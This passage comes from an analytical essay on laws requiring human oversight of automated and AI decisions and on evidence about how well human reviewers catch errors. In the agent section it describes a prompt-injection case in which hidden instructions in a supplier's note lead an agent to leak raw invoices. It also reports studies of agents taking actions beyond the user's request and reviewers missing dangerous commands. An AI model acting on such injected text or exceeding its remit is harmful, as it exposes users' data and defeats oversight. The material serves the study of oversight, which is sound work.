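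A system already on the market when the duties start will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A software company therefore has a reason to release its ranking program in November 2027 and then avoid changing the design. That could discourage it from fixing a confusing override screen if the fix would count as a significant change.

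### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's older rule on automated decisions, already applies to the supermarket chain. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although the article is worded as a right, the European Court of Justice treats it as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

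A computer may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side of the case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

A company can avoid Article 22 by meaningfully involving a person in the decision. According to the official guidance, this person should consider all the relevant data and have the power to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court ruled against Uber because the company had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic.

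Companies can also split a decision, so that one calculates a score and another formally decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to people with low scores almost every time. The EU court wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. A bank employee's involvement could then take the whole process outside Article 22, and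 the credit agency, which alone knew how it had produced the score, would owe no explanation under that article.

The ruling makes it much harder to present an automated decision as one made by a person in another company. Its reach is less clear, because a bank that gives the score a third of the weight may not be drawing strongly on it, and a cautious bank could add other factors that rarely change the outcome. Germany's section 35a leaves a wider gap for programs that only recommend a decision.

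As of late November 2026, the EU was considering a change to Article 22 but had not adopted it. The European Commission had proposed the change a year earlier as part of the Digital Omnibus, which would restate the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, saw this as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that human intervention could become a formality. The Council, which represents the member states, at first seemed to drop the list, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

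In May, the Council of the European Union's draft *Digital Omnibus* (2026) still contained a less conspicuous change, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A loan officer could make almost any lending decision, so a strict reading of "necessary" leaves banks little room to automate. Under the draft, they could automate most refusals and offer human review afterwards.

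The Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026, but negotiations could not start until the European Parliament agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Campaigners were still lobbying against the package on 19 November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

### Britain, California and Colorado

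Britain has already made the change that the EU is debating. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, with effect from February 2026. The American states started from a more permissive position and added rights to opt out or appeal.

| Law | May a computer alone make a significant decision? | What can the person affected demand? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only for a contract, with explicit consent or under a specific law | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, where the company relies on a contract or consent |
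| UK Act of 2025 | Generally yes, but only in narrow cases if it uses sensitive data such as health records | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| California privacy rules | Yes, after notice | To opt out or, if the business prefers, to appeal to a person |
| Colorado privacy rules | Yes | To opt out |

All four laws depend on what counts as human involvement, and California's rules define it most precisely. These rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If an employee meets only two of these conditions, the rules still apply to the business.

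Colorado's rules, in force since 2023, also recognize a middle category, "human reviewed", in which someone merely looks over the output and the consumer keeps the right to opt out. If a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and can change the result, the process is "human involved", and the company may refuse a request to opt out. This is a sensible way to deal with the clerk who approves everything, because employing one doesn't allow the company to refuse these requests. Colorado also passed a broader AI act in 2024 that provides for appeal to a person where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it the next year to allow time for revisions.

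The British Act is less specific about what a person must do. A decision is solely automated if nobody is meaningfully involved in it. When a company assesses whether someone was, it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may define meaningful involvement further by regulation, so they can respond quickly to new technology, but they could also lower the standard without a new act of Parliament.

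Some laws require a human decision-maker only for denials. Since 2025, California has allowed only a physician or other qualified professional to deny health insurance coverage on the ground that a treatment is medically unnecessary. A patient whose insurer approves the treatment has little reason to ask who made the decision.

### A person to hear the complaint

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires human oversight when a user contests a decision. A social network may let software delete a post without human review, but it must tell the user that the decision was automated. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint and bars the network from making that decision solely by automated means. Most small companies are exempt.

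Suppose the software removes 10,000 posts a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take staff 1,667 hours a day. If users contest 2 percent of the removals, staff could spend an hour on each complaint and need only 200 hours a day. They would also have information the software lacked, such as a user's explanation that a picture of a wound came from a first aid course.

This arrangement doesn't help users who don't complain, even if the software made the same mistake with their posts. The network could partly fix this by using successful complaints to find and restore similar posts. The word "supervise" is also vague enough that a manager who oversees a program answering thousands of complaints might claim to supervise the process, though that would largely defeat the purpose of giving people a second look.

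### Lighter rules for software that a person can check

The US exemption for clinical software in the 21st Century Cures Act has four conditions:

1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
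4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

A program that warns about a dangerous combination of drugs could qualify if it names the two drugs and the guideline they conflict with, which a doctor can check in a minute. If a learned model reports a 70 percent risk of sepsis without giving reasons, the doctor has nothing to review.

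The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also reasoned in its 2022 guidance that a doctor in an emergency may have no time to check a software recommendation. Software for urgent decisions therefore generally needs FDA review. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed other parts of the guidance. For example, it said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that offers only one recommendation, when only one option is clinically appropriate.

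This exemption replaces a regulator's review of the software with a doctor's review of each recommendation. That is reasonable for the drug warning, since the doctor knows the subject and can see the reasoning. It is not reasonable when the doctor has no time to read the reasons on the screen, because then nobody has checked the software.

The AI Act contains a similar exemption. Under Article 6(3), software in a sensitive field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves work a person has already finished or prepares material for a person to assess. A program that corrects the grammar of a recruiter's report could qualify. Software that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a program that ranks the applicants could not be exempt. A provider that leaves the judgment to a person may therefore not have to design its software for human oversight.

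### What the person is there to do

These laws all require human oversight, but for different reasons. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop may have. Six are most relevant to these laws, and each requires something different of the person.

| Purpose | What the person does | What that requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Replaces a mistaken or biased output | Information or judgment that the machine lacks |
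| Resilience | Stops the system or takes over when it fails | Practice, and enough time to act |
| Justification | Gives reasons for the decision | Knowledge of how the system reached its output |
| Dignity | Treats the affected person as someone to whom an answer is owed | Contact with that person |
| Accountability | Bears responsibility for the result | Real control over it |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Permission to take time |

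A person can also stand in for human values or serve as proof that somebody did something, help others to use the system, or simply keep a job that automation would have ended. (The three authors call the last of these the "warm body" role.)

One employee cannot easily serve every purpose of oversight. Someone employed to slow decisions down should take their time, but someone employed to stop a failing trading program must act in seconds. Making a person accountable for a system causes the most trouble when they lack control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system's maker by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

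Crootof and colleagues complain that regulators seldom say what purpose human oversight should serve. They describe the usual approach as "slap a human in it" and cite a count of more than forty government policies that require human involvement or oversight. They treat the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. They want lawmakers to specify the human's role and then regulate the person and the machine as one system, as they think regulators have done fairly well with railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

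The final AI Act partly answers this complaint. Article 14 states that oversight should prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the five abilities it lists for overseers mostly serve correction and resilience. But fundamental rights include dignity and equal treatment. An overseer who never meets an applicant may detect discrimination in the figures, but can't give that applicant a hearing. Article 22 of the GDPR has nearly the opposite emphasis. It lets people put their case and contest the decision, which serves dignity and justification at least as well as correction.

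How a regulator should judge human review depends on the purpose of the review. Suppose a bank's reviewer agrees with the computer in 99 cases out of 100. If the reviewer is there to correct errors, this could mean the computer is excellent or the reviewer isn't paying attention, and the regulator would have to recheck some of the cases to find out. If the reviewer is there to hear people and explain refusals, the rate of agreement is of little use to the regulator, who should instead ask applicants whether anyone listened to them and compare the explanations with the files.

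### Whether a human answer is worth having

The best defense of these laws is that a person who loses a home or a job can reasonably want someone to listen to their account, answer it and take responsibility for the decision, whether or not human oversight makes decisions more accurate. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment of human behavior on an automated profile of someone's personality, and it made no exception for accurate profiles. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that a judge should be someone who could one day be in the defendant's place, which no machine could. Tom Tyler and other psychologists have found that people accept unfavorable decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair and let them tell their side.

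This defense is strongest for decisions that involve moral judgment or mercy, such as those about punishment and child custody. It is much weaker for parking permits, where most people just want a quick and correct answer. It also applies only when the person deciding really listens. An employee who sends a standard letter without reading the complaint treats people with no more dignity than a computer, and arguably less, because the letter gives the false impression that somebody considered the case.

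In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), law professor Aziz Huq concluded that none of the reasons he examined justified a general right to a human decision: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the wish for individual treatment, and harm to others. Human officials, like machines, generalize from earlier cases, and many give poor reasons or none. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A credit score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20 percent risk later fail to repay.

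Huq makes a strong case against requiring a person to decide everything, but a weaker one against human review of a refusal. If a bank turns away everyone with a 20 percent risk of default, 80 of every 100 people it refuses would have repaid. The score is accurate for the group, but each of those 80 still has a reason to want someone to hear what makes their case different. A reviewer may not be able to identify them, in which case the review would have to be justified by the value of being heard.

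*Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) goes further than Huq and argues that people should sometimes have a right to demand an automated decision. Companies and governments would have a duty to use AI where it outperforms people, and in some circumstances the law would forbid human intervention. Lobel objects that lawmakers judge AI's failures in absolute terms and rarely compare them with human ones. She proposes comparing people and machines on six points: performance, scale and access, how easy their decisions are to understand, how easy their failures are to trace, how much they can improve, and who is liable for what they do.

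Clearing criminal records is a persuasive example. Many people qualify to have an old record cleared but have to apply for it. Lobel cites the legal scholar Colleen Chien's argument that the state should take over this burden by automating the process. Automatically clearing every eligible record helps people who would never have applied. A right to human review on request tends to miss these same people.

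Some of Lobel's other examples are less convincing. The essay cites a government estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious road crashes, but a computer that avoids those errors may make new ones, so actual crash rates are better evidence. Lobel also points to a rule that lets airliners fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if accurate instruments and an autopilot hold their altitude. Pilots still monitor the autopilot and must tell air traffic control if it fails, so the rule supports giving a machine a narrow task more than it supports excluding people.

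Lobel is right that it is unfair to compare automated systems with perfection, and that keeping a worse decision-maker in charge can lead to deaths. In 2023 and 2024, California's governor vetoed bills that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks. Lobel supports the 2023 veto and argues that the bill's two aims, protecting truckers' jobs and preventing crashes, should be kept separate. Crootof and colleagues would presumably agree that legislators should say which aim the human operator is meant to serve.

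None of Lobel's six points covers whether the affected person got a hearing. A right to automation could often exist alongside a right to an answer from a human. A patient might demand that the best available software read a scan, and also that a doctor explain the result and answer questions. The two rights conflict only if the doctor may also change the reading. In that case, the patient needs to know how often doctors are right when they overrule the software.

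## How well human reviewers perform

Lawmakers who require human oversight tend to assume that people can do it well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Others stress the official's discretion or ask for "meaningful" human input. The drafters rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms well, and when they mentioned research, they usually did so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

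Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it therefore makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame the official who approved the result.

He proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm in two stages before they adopt it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Without that evidence, it could not use the algorithm in the decision. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since a welfare agency can test its caseworkers on files with known errors and a person who loses a benefit cannot. But the evidence would go out of date whenever the agency changed its software, and few members of the public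 may want to read it.

### Approving what AI agents do

The newest evidence concerns AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending emails. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking a step that could do damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74 percent of the 86 deployed agent systems studied by Pan and colleagues relied primarily on human evaluation.

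Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the testers' answers with those of a classifier, a separate model that screens each command. The published totals give this breakdown:

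| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89 percent for the classifier. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number caught from the classifier's 937 to only 943. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

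Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, the results offer little support for asking people to approve every command.

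In ordinary use, users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts, which interrupt the work for approval of a single step. This rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are harmless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which describe what it intends to do.

Some approval requests don't contain enough information for anyone to answer them correctly. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what information the volunteers could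 see.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

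More information clearly helped, though it took longer to read and reviewers found the work more demanding. The final improvement, which came from rearranging the facts, could be due to chance because only 20 people used each version. Even with the best version, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had more reason to be suspicious. Every second request they saw was unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. Real users are in a position closer to that of the testers, so the rates in the table are probably optimistic.

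### Rules that people set for themselves

People could settle some of these decisions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

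One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60 percent of the excessive ones. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, who blocked 54 percent. The third group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only about 40 percent.

The third group did worse mainly because its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the first group. Like an executive who may cancel a trading plan, they had set a rule but could still decide later. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two intrusions without stopping anything the user needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups felt in control.

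In the second group, the AI model referred all seven excessive actions to the user, along with three of the eleven necessary ones. People approved 46 percent of the excessive actions. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven excessive actions, but also three necessary ones.

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task did not require it. Most participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but they may have done so because they liked the idea.

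### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Researchers were studying automation bias long before AI agents existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. It takes two forms. A doctor may prescribe the wrong drug because the software recommended it, or may overlook a dangerous combination because the software gave no warning. Either error can happen because the doctor didn't check, or because they checked but trusted the software over their own judgment.

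People also become less vigilant when they watch for something rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers fits this pattern, though boredom and a wish to finish could have the same effect.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. A reviewer with one hour a day can spend 12 minutes on each action in the first case and about 7 seconds in the second. At the 33 seconds per decision that Hossain's volunteers needed with the best layout, 500 decisions would take more than four and a half hours. A tired reviewer starts approving everything, so referring more actions can make the system less safe. In the same paper, people agreed only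 moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky, so some apparent errors are disagreements about risk.

Many users deal with overload by turning the questions off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, for example because the user had switched to a setting that allows everything. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run a script that did not reveal what the script would do. (Some reports involved both.)

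Reviewers may also relax over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for code written by people fell over roughly the same months.

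Yu and colleagues think habit explains the leniency better than justified trust, because the reviewers who became more lenient also commented less. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers should also have approved more of their code and commented less. The study shows that reviewers changed their behavior, but not whether they let more errors through.

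### Looking without seeing

An experiment with programmers comes closer to separating failures of attention from failures of judgment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent wrote code that passed the basic checks supplied with the task but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew the checks did not cover everything.

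They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced what each person had done before handing in the faulty code:

| Last stage reached | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
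| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example would not.

The six people who ran only the required check look inattentive, while the 14 failures in the last three rows seem to reflect poor judgment or a lack of skill. The 23 general checks could be either, since some people may not have bothered to think of a better test and others may not have known how. Skill did matter, since the six beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though both groups were small.

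Participants also put more time into the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. They seemed to become more alert after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

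### Managers and judges who overrule the score

Older field studies have an advantage over most of these experiments because they track what happened after real people overruled a recommendation. But the systems they studied were simple scoring tools, far less capable than current AI.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. An online test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The data covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires after testing began. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over one with a better grade, then compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

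Workers stayed 6 to 7 percent less time if their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Length of stay matters to these firms because the typical worker left after about three months, several weeks of which were paid training. The researchers could also measure output per hour for roughly a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

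Hoffman and colleagues did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. They also could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. They therefore also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Yellow and green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed roughly 12 to 14 percent longer than the red applicant did. This makes it less likely that managers had seen strengths that the test missed, though the comparison covers only applicants who were eventually hired.

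Judges' decisions allow a cleaner test, because courts often assign cases almost at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18 percent of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

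A judge may overrule the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, which is not an error of prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested. If releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 14 such cases, the judge's choice of whom to release made the result worse. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from comparable defendants released by more lenient judges.

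On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than chance.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't include. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

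The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so a judge who had time to question the defendant might do better. The court also could not let only the best tenth of judges overrule the algorithm, because the estimates show roughly how many good judges there are but are too imprecise to identify most of them.

People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges saw a recommendation in some bail cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. One explanation is that it made leniency less risky for judges, who could point to the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime. Public pressure doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic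 Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection were more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

### Reviewers who knew something the machine did not

Psychologists usually ask whether a person does better with AI than alone. A harder test is whether the two together do better than either one alone. If a doctor is right 70 percent of the time, the software 80 percent and the two together 75 percent, the software has helped the doctor, but it would be right more often without the doctor.

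A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared human-AI pairs with the better of the two working alone, using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, the pairs did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing among options, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Pairs also tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's. If anything, reviewers are now more likely to be the weaker partner in tasks that the AI does well.

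An average can hide reviewers who are very useful. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the score's inputs wrong, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

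The staff did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. A worker who had just read about earlier investigations had a reason to doubt a low score. The bail judges mostly worked from a single report, and Anthropic's testers saw only a command. Without separate information, a reviewer has little basis for noticing that an input is wrong. Having it does not guarantee a good decision, since the weaker judges used theirs badly.

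This study provides stronger evidence that people can catch software faults than that they forecast better than a working model. Staff could recognize many faulty scores and still be no better than a working model at predicting a child's future.

### Different failures need different remedies

If reviewers aren't paying attention, the obvious remedies are fewer questions, shorter shifts and occasional tests. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. Anthropic measured the same thing by swapping prompts. An agency that wanted to satisfy Green could run such a test cheaply before adopting a system and repeat it every few months.

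Such tests would do little to improve the bail judges' decisions. A judge who thinks hard about a defendant's race or last week's shocking case will still decide badly, and might do less harm by paying less attention to them. Reviewers with poor judgment need better information, training with feedback, or less power to overrule. Feedback may have helped Dissanayake's programmers. After they saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, although some of the increase could have come from practice or from suspecting that the tasks contained traps. Judgment is also harder to measure, because someone has to follow the cases that reviewers overruled and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

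A third problem is that some reviewers defer to a machine to avoid blame. Alertness and training won't solve this, because these reviewers need to know that a reasonable override won't count against them if it turns out badly.

Reviewers may pay more attention if they make their decision earlier. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent, watched it as it ran and inspected its work when it finished. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when reviewing a plan. But approving a plan would not have stopped the invoice leak, because the agent departed from its instructions later.

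Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who sees two such requests a week has time to read them and is less likely to approve them out of habit.

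## Whether AI systems count as automatic processes

When a person approves nearly everything an AI system proposes, the system in practice decides alone. Its owner might then want the protection that some laws give to automatic processes. But lawmakers wrote those protections for timers, routers and trading formulas. A learned model resembles these in some ways, but in others it is closer to a clerk with discretion.

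### Four machines compared

A timer deletes each file after thirty days. A news site ranks articles by votes minus twice their age in hours, so an article with 50 votes after ten hours scores 30 and appears below one with 40 votes after two hours, which scores 36. A video service uses a model trained on millions of viewers' habits to estimate what each of them will watch next. A language-model agent receives a request in ordinary words, such as "sell my old furniture", and works out the steps itself.

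| | Is the outcome fixed in advance? | Can an outsider predict it? | Does it select among options? | Can its owner steer it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion timer | Yes | Yes, from the setting | No | Yes, by resetting it |
| Sorting formula | Yes, once the votes are in | Yes, with pencil and paper | Yes | Yes, by changing the formula |
| Recommendation model | Only if nobody updates it | Only by running it | Yes | Yes, by retraining it or changing its goal |
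| Language-model agent | Usually not | Roughly, after many tests | Yes, including what to do next | Yes, with one sentence |

Like AI, the sorting formula selects, and all four owners can interfere with their systems. Learned models differ mainly in how hard it is to predict what they will do and to notice that someone has steered them. An inspector can find a changed number in a timer's settings, but retraining may change billions of numbers at once, none of which has a meaning the inspector could look up.

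### "Without selection of the material"

An American conduit keeps its safe harbor under section 512(a) only if it does not select what it carries. The best-known case on whether a learned model's selections count as the company's own was decided under a different statute, section 230, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides.

In the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had copied a dangerous "challenge" from a video she had not searched for. According to the complaint, TikTok's algorithm put the video on the girl's "For You Page" using her age, her activity and other data. The trial judge dismissed the case under section 230, but the appeals court reinstated the claims based on the algorithm, reasoning that TikTok "makes choices about the content recommended" and that its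 recommendations were therefore its own speech. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided the previous month, in which the Supreme Court had treated a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression under the First Amendment.

The Third Circuit limited its decision in two ways. It did not rule on algorithms that respond only to users' online behavior, and it suggested that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos if Nylah had found the video through a search.

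Critics attacked the court's step from the First Amendment to Section 230. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) notes that *Moody* never uses the phrase "first-party speech". Section 230 also defines the services it covers to include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which is hard to reconcile with losing protection for picking and choosing. Even *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024), which welcomes the outcome, doubts the court's reasoning.

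Later courts have disagreed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that section 230 protected Facebook from a claim that its algorithm had radicalized the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. The court compared ranking posts to an editor choosing front-page articles. A New York appeals court added in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) that if recommendations are a company's own speech, the First Amendment protects them anyway.

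The law is unsettled for section 230. The disagreement matters less for section 512(a), because both federal appeals courts described algorithmic ranking as editorial, and the committee reports on section 512(a) treat selection the same way. If the radio station in those reports let a learned model choose its songs, no employee would have picked them, but the station would still be deciding what to send. Reading section 512(a) this way is an inference, though it fits the text, under which automatic operation alone is not enough.

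The closest copyright ruling suggests a more tolerant approach. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that YouTube's "related videos" feature did not disqualify it from the safe harbor for stored files, partly because the feature was fully automated and responded only to what users did. However, that safe harbor does not include the phrase about selection.

Most social networks could not use section 512(a) for their feeds anyway, because they store files. The phrase matters more to an email provider whose machine-learned spam filter discards messages. Under a literal reading, a provider that discards some messages has selected the rest. A court would more likely distinguish removing junk from what senders chose to transmit from deciding what people should receive, but this is also a prediction. The provider's position would be much weaker if the same model began promoting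 some senders' messages over others.

### Who makes the copy when a model writes it

When a chatbot user types a request, software produces the answer without anyone at the company looking at it. *Cablevision* held that the customer who pressed "record" made the recording, and by that reasoning the chatbot user would be the copier. OpenAI argued similarly in Munich, where GEMA, the German music rights society, sued over ChatGPT's reproduction of the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI said the lyrics could not have appeared without a user's input.

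The court rejected this argument in November 2025. "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this," it said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025). An editor's summary at the head of the judgment, LG München I (2025), gives the test as *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. OpenAI had this control because it operated the model. Control can pass to users who provoke an infringing answer, perhaps by pasting in half a song and demanding the rest, but simple prompts, such as a request for the lyrics, are not enough.

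On 31 July 2026, the same court reached a similar result against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA had entered simple prompts that gave a song's title, lyrics and style. GEMA repeated the prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the results that most resembled the originals.

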